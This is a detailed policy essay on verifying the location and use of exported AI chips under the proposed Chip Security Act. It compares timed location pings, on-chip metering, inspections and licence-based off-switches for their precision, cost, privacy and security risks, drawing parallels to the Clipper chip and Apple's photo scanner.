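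The timing method is public and Nvidia has published the code of its monitoring agent, so both are clearly more open than Clipper, whose cipher was secret. However, the June amendment does not require companies to publish location-check software, and Commerce's reports to Congress may include a classified annex. A short clause requiring publication would have made the Action Fund's claim much stronger.

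### Does the Act forbid kill switches?

The Action Fund claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, and quotes the rule of construction as evidence. But that clause only limits what the Act directs Commerce to require. It does not prohibit anything. The June 2026 amendment does not contain the words "backdoor" or "spyware", and the closest it comes to mentioning either is the clause's wording on cybersecurity.

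Others have made the same mistake. The day before the House committee's vote, the national-security advocacy group FDD Action told members in its *Action Alert* (2026) that the clause "ensures" that required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. CSIS described the draft as "prohibiting" features that could disable chips. The Foundation for American Innovation was more careful, saying only that the bill did not call for kill switches. That is true of the main duty, although the bill as introduced ordered a study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips.

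The Action Fund also says that it does not want kill switches, and there is no reason to doubt that. Foster, who co-leads the House bill, does want something close to one. Before he and Huizenga introduced the bill, he told Reuters that he wanted to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. He considered the second goal technically harder and now plans to pursue it in a separate bill. His plan for a separate bill supports the narrower claim that the location requirement does not include a kill switch, because he would not need another bill if it did.

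### Apple's Secure Enclave and Clipper

CNAS took a position between the two camps in December 2024, five months before the bill appeared. Its primer discusses hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or its firmware that check or enforce a rule about how or where someone uses the chip. CNAS praises Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, for putting the customer's security and privacy first. It contrasts the module with Clipper, whose built-in access exposed the customer's private data to government officials. Since both are hardware, CNAS argues that the design determines whether such a mechanism is acceptable.

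Asking whether a control exposes the owner's data and whom it serves is more useful than asking whether every control on a chip is a backdoor. Apple's Secure Enclave protects the keys to the owner's data and does not give the government a copy. It also helps Apple stop owners from installing unauthorised software, so the same component can protect an owner from thieves and limit what she may do. A location check leaves the owner's data alone, as the Secure Enclave does, but like the Clipper chip it is mainly meant to serve a government. It might occasionally help an owner recover stolen chips.

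CNAS applies the term to much more than pings. One of its examples, "bandwidth bottlenecking", limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed, to stop a buyer linking enough of them to train the most advanced models. Another, "offline licensing", gives a chip permission to do a fixed amount of work. The chip counts its operations and slows down or stops when the permission runs out. CNAS believes that good designs can avoid secret monitoring and insecure back doors. It may be right, but an openly documented licence that stops a hospital's chips would still be the kind of control Reber objected to. The Action Fund defends pings on the grounds that they cannot read anything or switch anything off, but that defence does not apply to offline licensing, which is designed to switch chips off.

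CNAS recommends country-level location checks, which it says the industry could introduce immediately, but calls for more research before anyone relies on riskier mechanisms. It warns that commercial security features are rarely built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and that a rushed design could force a choice between security and usability.

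## What location verification reveals

The encryption fights showed that a control built for one party can expose what users meant to keep private. A location ping gives outsiders some information about the chip and its owner, though it doesn't give them a key to the customer's data. How much they learn depends on how precisely the ping's timing can locate the chip, how often the checks run, and what other records they can combine with the results.

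### How a timed check works

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended timing a chip's replies. A later plan with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, drew on interviews with seven professors and explains how this might work in practice. In outline:

1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark server and identifies itself with a certificate that the manufacturer stored in it. Most GPUs cannot do this alone, so a central processor passes the messages on for them.
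2. The landmark sends a new random number, so that the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
4. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives, and checks that the right key made it.
5. The landmark repeats the test, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time. Heavy network traffic can slow a reply down but cannot speed it up.
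6. Other landmarks near the chip's supposed location run the same test. The chip must be somewhere that fits all their results.

Each reply puts an upper limit on the distance, *d*, between the chip and the landmark:

*d* ≤ *v*(*t* − *p*)/2

Here *t* is the time between sending the number and receiving the signature, *p* is the least time the chip could need to compute the signature, and *v* is the speed of the signal. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, and no signal can travel faster than about 300,000 km per second.

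Suppose a company says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore, about 300 km away, receives the chip's reply in 5 milliseconds. Setting *p*, the signing time, to zero gives the greatest possible distance. In 5 milliseconds, a signal in fibre can make a round trip of 1,000 km, so the chip is at most 500 km away. Even if the owner had a link that ran at the speed of light, the chip could be at most 750 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre, or 13 at the speed of light, so the chip cannot be in Hainan.

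This does not prove that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, because the area within 500 km of Singapore also includes Singapore itself and part of Indonesia. If a second landmark, in Kuala Lumpur, got a reply in 1 millisecond, the chip would have to be within 100 km of that city at fibre speed, or 150 km at the physical limit, which would rule out Singapore too.

At fibre speed, each millisecond added to *p* shrinks the circle by 100 km. If engineers knew that no chip could sign in less than 1 millisecond, they could reduce the first circle from 500 km to 400 km. But if they set *p* too high, the circle would be too small, and the check might clear a chip that was outside it.

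### Why a slow reply proves little

An owner can delay a reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so the check is much better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at showing that it has been moved. If the chip in Kuala Lumpur took 30 milliseconds to answer, the circle around Singapore would grow to a radius of 3,000 km at fibre speed, which would include both Hainan and Kuala Lumpur. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which tested a location check on rented GPUs, calls this kind of timing "one-sided evidence".

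Slow replies are common on the ordinary internet. The blog post *AI Compute Governance* compares the delays from Canada's Fraser Valley to Amazon and Microsoft data centres in September 2024. Amazon's replies were several times faster than Microsoft's, which took so long that, by the formula alone, the servers could have been across the Pacific.

Someone hiding a chip might deliberately slow its replies. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that this could widen the area where the chip might be until it covered the whole globe, which would look suspicious. A badly configured network could cause similar delays, so they would be a good reason to send an inspector but a poor reason to punish anyone. The implementation plan would flag a chip only if the readings stayed suspicious over hours or days.

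A fast reply is convincing only if nobody has extracted the chip's secret key. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's keys are on the chip and very hard to remove, though a determined attacker might still try. An attacker who controlled a landmark could falsify its timings, which is one reason to compare results from many landmarks. The check also cannot find a chip that is switched off, so it would miss a diversion during shipping or in a warehouse (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

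One response to key theft is to identify each GPU by its physical peculiarities instead of a key. Tee and Happel propose this in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, and correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests. This might make the check harder to cheat, but it could be worse for privacy, because the fingerprint comes from tiny manufacturing differences that the owner cannot change. A manufacturer can create a key for one purpose and later replace it. Any other program that could run the same test might also recognise the chip, as websites could recognise a Pentium III by its serial number.

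### How precisely a ping can locate a chip

IAPS compared three ways of finding a chip. GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but equipment costing about $200 can fool it, and its signals may not reach inside a data centre. A chip could also report the mobile-phone masts and Wi-Fi routers around it, which would locate it to within 50 to 500 metres in good conditions, but this would probably require an antenna and is also easy to manipulate. Timing a chip's replies locates it only to within 10 to 1,000 km, but is the hardest of the three methods to fake. The most secure method therefore reveals the least about a chip's location, which helps supporters of the Chip Security Act make their case.

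The published measurements come mostly from ordinary computers. Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz (2022) achieved a median error of less than 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, according to the implementation plan. In *BFT-PoLoc*, Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024) located computers to within 100 km across much of the area they tested, and the plan says they used 450 landmarks in the United States. Europe and the United States both have dense, fast networks. In countries with fewer connections, an internet provider may send even domestic traffic through a neighbouring country, and accuracy there still needs testing, according to the plan. This gap matters because many of the alleged smuggling routes run through Southeast Asia.

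There is less evidence from AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary prototype worked on Nvidia's H100, but give no figure for its accuracy. The prototype shows that the chip can take part in a timed exchange, not how well the exchange would locate it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports locating a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to within 79 km, and a much older V100 to within 298 km. The difference was due to the landmarks near each chip, not the chips' ages. The B200 was in a region with many landmarks, while the nearest reliable landmark to the V100 was farther away.

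These results help explain why supporters promise different levels of precision. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund mentions a 50-mile (80 km) radius, almost exactly what the B200 test achieved. The Foundation for American Innovation's median of about 60 miles is close to the European result. But a median error of 60 miles means half the errors are larger, and the V100 figure equals 185 miles. A 50-mile radius is therefore realistic where there are plenty of landmarks, but not guaranteed everywhere.

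"Country-level" precision means that the area where a chip could be does not cross the wrong border, so the acceptable uncertainty depends on how far away that border is. An uncertainty of 298 km would be acceptable for a chip in Kuala Lumpur, which is well over 1,000 km from Hainan, but too large for one in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from China. The implementation plan suggests adding landmarks near such borders, or using a secure form of satellite positioning for the data centres closest to them.

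Some of the figures are also estimates rather than strict limits. Signals rarely take the straightest route, so a circle based on the speed of light is usually much larger than necessary. To shrink it, the plan would time messages between the landmarks, whose distances from one another are known, and use the results to draw a curve showing the greatest distance each delay normally represents. About 95% of the known distances would fall below the curve. The other 5% would be farther than it allows, even though nobody is cheating. A chip with an unusually direct connection could also seem closer than it is, though never closer than the speed of light permits. A regulator might reasonably use the estimates to decide which chips to look at first, and the strict limit when it needs to be sure.

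More landmarks would improve enforcement but reduce the owner's privacy. According to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that even in the best conditions, a landmark system could hardly locate a chip more precisely than to within about 20 km. That is too coarse to tell apart two data centres in the same area. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for more secure chips, notes that a landmark very close to a chip could locate it far more precisely. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that a timed check would not show "even where exactly the chip is". That is true of the systems now under discussion, but the precision depends on where the operator puts the landmarks.

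### What it would cost

In 2024 IAPS estimated that setting up a software system and maintaining it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware alone at under $1 million and add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Even $12.5 million a year is small for this industry, as it comes to $12.50 a year per chip when spread over a million exported chips.

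CSET's September 2026 study, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, found that pings and physical inspections were the two best methods of verifying location. Pings did best in its cost-benefit analysis, and the authors thought the most effective system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections.

The figures for firmware and landmarks leave out some of the owners' costs. Firewalls normally block location-check messages, so every data centre would have to change its settings to let them through, and someone would have to investigate each false alarm. These costs would probably not change CSET's ranking, because inspections also take up owners' time.

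The low price of pings also matters for privacy. An inspector might visit a data centre once a year, but a landmark could easily ping every chip once an hour, producing 8,760 records per chip per year. The expense of inspections limits how much a government can watch, but any limit on pings would have to come from the rules.

### Who learns what

A ping gives different information to each party involved.

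| Party | What it can learn |
|---|---|
| Landmark operator | Which chip answered, its firmware, its network address, the time, and how far away it could be |
| Company that combines the results | The chip's approximate region and, over time, any moves or missing replies |
| Internet provider | That a machine at a certain address exchanged encrypted messages with a landmark, and when |
| Commerce Department | Whatever the company reports or Commerce demands, plus the owner and current user if Commerce keeps a register |

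The first two parties may be the same company. If Nvidia ran the landmarks, it would see every reply from the covered chips it had sold.

The network address may reveal more than the timing. Internet addresses belong to particular companies or providers, and anyone can look up many of them in public records. The timing might show only that a chip was within 80 km of Kuala Lumpur, while the address showed whose data centre it was in. The owner could hide the address behind a relay, but that would slow the reply and widen the area where the chip could be.

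IAPS suggests that a register could also record each chip's serial number, the company that bought it, and the place or country where it was installed. According to El Español, the company Lucid Computing is developing signed certificates that would show who has access to a chip as well as where it is.

In bulk, these records could reveal something about the owner's work. IAPS lists this as a benefit because regulators could look for large groups of active chips in one region, which might mean that someone was training an AI model there, and roughly estimate its size. For example, 50,000 H100s at one site could perform about 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set that speed as the threshold at which owners had to report a computing cluster. The pings would show only the site's capacity, not what the chips were doing, but a competitor would still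 value knowing that a company had just switched on another 20,000 chips.

Location-checking software can also send data that isn't needed to locate a chip. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese news report, Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia the network delays in the same package as each chip's power use, temperature and configuration.

### When location data becomes surveillance

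People who argue about encryption usually distinguish between content and metadata. Content is what someone says or writes. Metadata is information about the communication, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. Clipper exposed content through the session key and metadata through the chip's serial number.

A location ping resembles only the serial number, because it identifies a device to an outsider without revealing its contents. But a system that reads no content can still affect privacy, and supporters of the Chip Security Act go too far if they suggest otherwise.

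Location alone can reveal a great deal. Krebs on Security's *Why Your Wi-Fi Router Doubles as an Apple AirTag* (2024) describes how University of Maryland researchers used publicly available data from Apple to locate billions of devices, including Starlink satellite terminals. Without reading any messages, they could follow the destruction of Gaza and the movements of Russian and Ukrainian troops, and in many cases identify the soldiers.

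Unlike a soldier's satellite terminal, an AI chip sits in a rack for years and doesn't travel with a person. Some foreign data centres also already disclose more than a ping would. Avellar and Grunewald note that those approved under BIS's "validated end user" programme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. For these companies, a country-level ping is closer to a customs check than to surveillance.

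The case is harder when the site itself is secret. An allied defence ministry might not want an American company to know that it has 5,000 AI chips near a particular air base, even to within 80 km, and would have good reason to prefer an inspector with a security clearance. A start-up that has not told its competitors where it is building might have a similar concern, on a smaller scale.

IAPS maintains that its mechanisms "would not allow any kind of invasive, unilateral monitoring", because they let owners make claims about their chips that others can verify. This describes a voluntary system well, but it fits less well once the law requires a reply, since an owner who must answer every ping is no longer choosing to make a claim. How intrusive the system then becomes depends on ordinary administrative decisions. Requiring one successful ping a month and deleting the record after a week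 would trouble very few companies. Requiring hourly pings, keeping the records for ten years and matching them to a register of owners would amount to surveillance of those companies, even though each ping is harmless on its own.

Hoefer opposes tracking partly because a chip's location does not show who is using it. A regulator might respond to this objection by asking who owns and who rents each chip. That would make the location data much more useful, but also much more intrusive.

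### Designs that reveal less

A country-level rule needs only a yes or no. Client Presence Verification, which AbdelRahman Abdou and two colleagues developed for uses such as online gambling, gives roughly that kind of answer. *Determining Physical Location on the Internet* (Schneier on Security, 2016) explains that a device claims to be inside a certain region, and the system uses network delays and the geometry of triangles to confirm or reject the claim. Applied to AI chips, it could report "in Malaysia" to Commerce and nothing more. However, the operator of the landmarks, the servers that measure the delays, could still keep those measurements. The chip's owner would have privacy from the operator only if the operator deleted its records.

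*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* offers stronger protection by reversing the roles. The chip would contact the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and time the reply. It would then work out its own location and sign a statement such as "this device is in an allowable area", so the regulator would not learn its exact location. But the regulator would have to trust the clock and software of a chip held by someone who might want to cheat. This would probably require much better tamper protection than today's chips have, so it could not help with the first round of requirements under the Act.

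Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes an advocate of "local verification", in which the machines at a site regularly check that their neighbours are still there. The checks would show an outsider that the machines were together, but not where they were. This could catch someone who removed a few servers, but not someone who shipped the whole group to China. Occasionally pinging one machine would make the method work better, because locating that machine would also locate the others.

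Anonymous attestation could hide which chip had answered, but it would make a missing chip harder to trace. For a cloud company with thousands of chips at a known address, the yes-or-no answer seems the best compromise for now. It needs no new hardware, and most of its benefit would come from a simple rule on what the landmark operator may keep and share.

### Are inspections more private?

On-site audits, which the June 2026 amendment would also accept, reveal far more than timed checks. Under the procedure Avellar and Grunewald propose, a company would submit a list of serial numbers, a map of its racks, its shipping records and the names of the staff who would meet the inspectors. The inspectors would then photograph the equipment and upload the pictures to a BIS database. Avellar and Grunewald expect inspections and timed checks to be equally effective, but rate inspections "invasive"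 and timed checks "not invasive".

That rating concerns access to the building, not how much data builds up afterwards. An inspection happens on a particular day, and the owner can watch what the inspectors do. A company worried about revealing what happens inside its building will probably prefer pings, while one worried about a continuous record may prefer an annual visit. Both methods need a register of the chips that should be there.

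Avellar and Grunewald also suggest selecting GPUs at random and giving their owners a day or two to ship them to a nearby American embassy or trade office, where staff would check them and send them back. This need not disrupt a data centre much, since operators already replace faulty GPUs, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056. The government would learn that a chip was nearby without seeing the building or keeping a record of the chip's movements. But customers who already suspected American chips of containing backdoors might not trust a chip that American officials had held for a week.

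Many foreign buyers may have to accept both remote checks and physical inspections. TechRadar reports that Nvidia will require foreign neoclouds to run Fleet Intelligence and will inspect equipment after delivery. Under CSET's preferred system, owners selected for inspection would also be subject to location pings.

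## Whether a chip's use can be reported without exposing the work

A location ping works regardless of what the chip is computing, but a usage report has to give an outsider some information about that work. Supporters hope to limit that information to a single fact, such as that a company trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nobody has yet built a system that does this securely for a large training run.

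Governments have relied on developers to tell them about large training runs. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither came with an independent technical check on the developers' figures. The original Chip Security Act would only have ordered a study of workload checks, and none of these measures requires a chip to report its own work.

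A developer can lie in its own reports. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a company that claims to use 20% of its data centre for training and the rest for running finished models, when it is using the whole data centre to train one model. If the company rented its chips, the cloud provider's records might expose the lie, but a company that owns its data centre keeps those records itself.

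### What a chip could measure

| Measurement | What it could show a regulator | What else it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Operations performed | The size of a training run | How much a developer is investing in its next model |
| Hours of use | Whether the declared work accounts for all the chip's time | When the company is busy |
| Number of linked chips | Whether a cluster could train an advanced model | The company's capacity |
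| Data passing between chips | Whether several jobs belong to one run | Parts of the model or its training data |
| Snapshots of memory | Whether the developer trained the model as declared | The model itself |

Snapshots of a chip's memory give the most detailed evidence of how it was used. The chip copies its memory at random moments and stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of each copy. An auditor later asks the developer for the full copies, checks them against the hashes, and uses the developer's code and data to confirm that each copy leads to the next. This shows the auditor nearly everything the developer wanted to protect, while counting the chip's operations reveals much less.

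### Counting operations without revealing the total

Petrie and Aarne's design belongs to a family called FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". It adds a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and seals the two in a case that detects tampering. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this processor. On a large cluster, the count would work like this:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory. The guarantee processor picks a new session number and sets its count to zero.
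2. It counts the operations as the chip performs them.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its log. This lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.
5. When training ends, a guarantee processor adds up the counts behind the finished model, compares the total with the limit and signs the answer.

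The log needs a separate entry for each chip because a running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends a result back. If B passed on only a total of 3,000, A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries of 2,000 and 1,000 give the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small next to the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

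If *c*₁ is the count for the first chip, *c*₂ for the second, and so on, the total for *n* chips is

*C* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

The certificate could extend the signed reply that a root of trust gives in remote attestation:

*s* = Sign(*k*; *r*, *h*, *m*, "*C* < *L*")

As before, *k* is the secret key, *r* is the regulator's random number and *h* is the firmware's fingerprint. The new terms are *m*, a fingerprint of the finished model, and *L*, the limit on operations. If *L* is 10²⁶, a developer that used 2 × 10²⁵ operations and one that used 9 × 10²⁵ would give the same answer. The regulator would not learn the total, the number of chips or how the model works.

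It would learn much more if it could choose *L* freely and ask repeatedly. By halving the range each time, it could narrow the total to within about a thousandth of 10²⁶ with ten yes-or-no answers. The guarantee processor therefore has to reject every limit except the agreed one.

Petrie and Aarne suggest exporting the log with the results, so that developers can later combine separate pieces of work without counting anything twice. The log also has to stay private, because anyone who read it could see how many chips the developer had used and how much work each had done.

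### What the regulator and the owner have to trust

The regulator must be able to trust the count. Today's GPUs provide little usage data that an outsider can rely on, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). Nvidia's H100 has counters for its operations, but Ansari notes that they were meant for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

Even an accurate count can miss work done earlier. A developer could train a model up to the limit, then disguise the results as training data for a new run. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could block outside data until an auditor confirmed its source, though the auditor might have to read samples of it. The processor could also impose a delay between runs. With a limit of 10²⁶ and a three-month delay, a developer that wanted to reach 10²⁷ would need ten runs, and the nine waits between them would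 total 27 months.

The case also has to keep the secret key safe while letting out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from the AI chip. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the highest American security rating for hardware of this kind, and the two companies that sold them had published little about how their defences worked. That secrecy could hide flaws, as Clipper's did. If FlexHEG's designers adopted one of these devices' cases, outsiders could inspect the processor's published code and still know little about the case protecting it.

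The owner takes a different risk, that someone could steal the model. To check a training run, the guarantee processor may need to read the chip's memory, which holds the model, so a thief who took control of the processor might be able to copy it. A thief who copied the regulator's records would find no models, because a FlexHEG device would keep the model inside the case and send out only the result of the check, unlike Clipper, which sent out its session keys. Location software carries less of this risk because it doesn't need to read the chip's memory.

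### Checks on the chip and checks from outside

Some proposals would use the security features AI chips already have. The chip's root of trust signs a record of the software and data loaded for a job. An auditor can read the record, or approved software can check it and issue a certificate without showing the auditor the details. This would be quicker to introduce than FlexHEG, but Petrie and Aarne doubt it could withstand a sophisticated owner with unrestricted access to the machine. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues say that such reports could protect trade secrets, but warn that careless designs could give governments a new means of surveillance.

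Other proposals avoid trusting the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device would hash the data passing through and send the inspector only the hashes. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, would let the operator confirm that the inspector was receiving nothing else. Later the inspector would pick some of the hashes, and the operator would send the matching data to a secure facility, where it would be checked against the declared work. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

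The design is for a data centre that answers customers' requests. The inspector would never read the data, but the operator would have to store customers' prompts and the model's replies for as long as the agreement required, even if it now deletes prompts. This archive would attract thieves, like the stores of keys that experts criticised in 1997.

Electrical sensors collect much less information. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to one GPU's power supply, recorded the current during permitted work, and looked for later readings that did not match. The method caught nearly all the hidden training, but could miss it if the operator had secretly trained a model during the original recording. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulated whole data centres and found that an outside meter could detect training in which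 many chips work in step. Measuring how much computation took place is harder. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that power readings alone put only a loose limit on how much hidden work could have taken place. They also cite research in which other physical readings revealed a model's design.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends using chip features, network taps and sensors as separate layers, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. But each layer would also collect more information about the chips' owner.

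### How close the technology is

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, "requires R&D" and speculative. Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", among the least mature, and software location checks as near-term. Ansari based the ratings on published research, not new tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

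Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If the firms started at the end of 2026, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari suggests adapting chips' existing counters for domestic rules, if the companies cooperate, and saving sealed guarantee processors for international agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections could often substitute for technology that is not ready.

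### Apple's photo scanner

The closest parallel in the encryption fights is client-side scanning, in which software on someone's device checks its contents and reports only matches. In August 2021 Apple announced a scanner for photos that American users were uploading to its iCloud storage. An iPhone would compare each photo's fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. The system would reveal nothing about the matches until an account had about 30 of them. An Apple employee would then review the matching images before the company reported the user.

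Apple's scanner, like the certificate for a training run, was meant to hide everything below a threshold. Fourteen security experts, most of whom had also written the 1997 report against key escrow, still opposed the idea in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). They objected that the software would search people's devices without suspicion of a crime, and that a government could press for other material to be added to the list. Users could not easily check what the fingerprints represented, because the original images were illegal to possess. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted Apple's fingerprinting software and produced two different images with the same fingerprint.

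Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it said that scanning for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have forced messaging services to scan for abuse images, even in encrypted chats. In November 2025 the EU's member governments agreed on a version that left scanning voluntary. They still had to settle a final text with the European Parliament, which had voted in 2023 to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages.

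A limit on operations would be easier to inspect than Apple's list, because anyone can read the number 10²⁶ and nobody can hide a second target inside it. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also discusses recording hashes of training data and checking that a developer did not use certain kinds of data. If the device compared those hashes with a secret list of forbidden material, it would be doing client-side scanning in a data centre. The privacy objections would be weaker for a company's training data than for a family's photos, but, as with Apple's list, the owner could not know what the software was checking for.

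### Who can change the question

Whoever controls the rule can change what gets reported, a weakness that a FlexHEG device shares with Apple's scanner. A firmware update could lower the limit, or make the device report an exact total instead of a yes or no. The original idea for FlexHEG included a permanent ban on future rules that would make chips report back to the authorities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that such a ban is probably not feasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms like "backdoor" precisely enough for unchangeable firmware to detect one. Even if they did, the people who set the rules might not agree to restrict themselves.

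Supporters reply that open code and shared control can limit the danger. Owners could read each new version before installing it, and the guarantee processor would reject any update without enough signatures. Under "*k*-of-*n*" approval, *n* parties hold separate keys and at least *k* of them must sign. If seven governments held keys and five had to sign, no government could impose a rule alone, and any three could block a rule by refusing to sign.

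Apple offered similar safeguards. It promised to use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions, and to publish a value that would let users check that they all had the same list. Many critics still opposed the plan. Shared control should work better between rivals, since China would have good reason to refuse an update that helped the United States spy on its chips. But the signatories could vote to change the approval process itself, and under a purely American law, the Commerce Department could set the rule without anyone else's signature.

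Owners could have the right to refuse updates. Petrie and Aarne think this would work if the device only proved what the owner had done, because each certificate would show which version of the rules it followed. A government could still reject certificates from an old version, but the refusal would at least be visible. A version that nobody could replace would protect owners most firmly against new demands, but it would also keep any security flaws unless the owners agreed to a repair.

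## Whether others could seize a remote off-switch

Abelson and colleagues warned in 1997 that outsiders can seize access built for one party. Outsiders who seized a remote off-switch could shut down a data centre or a hospital's scanners. David Reber of Nvidia was referring to this danger when he compared the switch to a remote control that lets a car dealer operate a buyer's parking brake. The June 2026 amendment would not direct the Commerce Department to require an off-switch, but researchers have designed several.

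The danger depends on whether a chip keeps running or shuts down when it receives no signal. If chips run until they receive a stop command, a thief who steals the key that signs the command can shut them down. If chips need their licences renewed to keep running, stealing the key that signs the licences mainly helps smugglers keep their chips running. Honest owners are then at greater risk from renewals that fail to arrive than from a stolen key.

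### A command to stop

The simplest off-switch is a signed command that shuts down any chip that receives it. The chipmaker or a government agency would hold the secret signing key, and anyone who stole it could shut down every chip they could reach over a network. If the rightful holder lost the key or refused to use it, the chips would keep working.

A stop command would do little against smugglers, who could unplug the network cable. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. The risk of someone else seizing the switch would fall mostly on honest owners, who leave their chips connected.

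*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that a chip should switch itself off, or do less, when it enters an unauthorised area. The aim is to leave smugglers with fewer working chips, not to provide perfect security. The location check would then act as an off-switch without anyone sending a command. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers could flood landmark servers with traffic until the servers stopped working. This would be a nuisance if a missed check only prompted an inspection, but if it disabled the chip, attackers could cause an outage without stealing any key.

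### A licence that runs out

Under RAND's "offline licensing" proposal of January 2024, a chip would need a new licence after a fixed amount of work. Without one, according to Ansari, it would fall to 1% of its normal performance. An H100 could still perform about 20 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which might keep a small medical program running. But 10,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of only 100 licensed ones, far too few to train an advanced model. Intel already runs a similar commercial scheme, Intel On Demand, in which customers pay to unlock features of processors they own.

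Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a stricter version that a firmware update could add to existing chips:

1. A regulator signs a small file with its secret key. The file names one chip, carries a licence number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week's work at 1.7 billion cycles a second.
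2. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is in its firmware. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It stores the number, so that the owner cannot use the licence twice, and starts work.
4. It counts down the cycles. At zero it looks for another licence, and if it has none it refuses to compute anything.

An owner could load several licences in advance, so the chip would not need a constant connection. But the number of licences might be limited, because the chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of secure memory to record them. If it had 100 bits and each licence used one, a licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. Longer licences protect a hospital from a short interruption but also let a stolen chip run for longer.

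A thief who copied the regulator's key could write licences for any chip and sell them to smugglers. He could not stop a hospital's chips with the key alone, but the design seems to let him do so if he has also broken into the hospital's server. Each chip rejects any licence number lower than the last one it used. The thief could therefore give a chip a licence with the highest possible number, and it would then reject every genuine licence. The designers could prevent this by limiting how much the number may increase from one licence to the next.

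If the regulator lost its key, chips would stop one by one as their licences ran out. The chipmaker could probably restore them with new firmware containing a new public key. The chips would also stop if the regulator refused to issue licences, but the system is designed to allow that. Petrie suggests that regulators might withhold licences widely if someone discovered very dangerous capabilities in an advanced model.

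### Thousands of small locks

Someone with a laboratory and physical access to a chip might disable a single meter or firmware check. Petrie's 2025 design therefore spreads thousands of "security blocks" through the chip, each controlling an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

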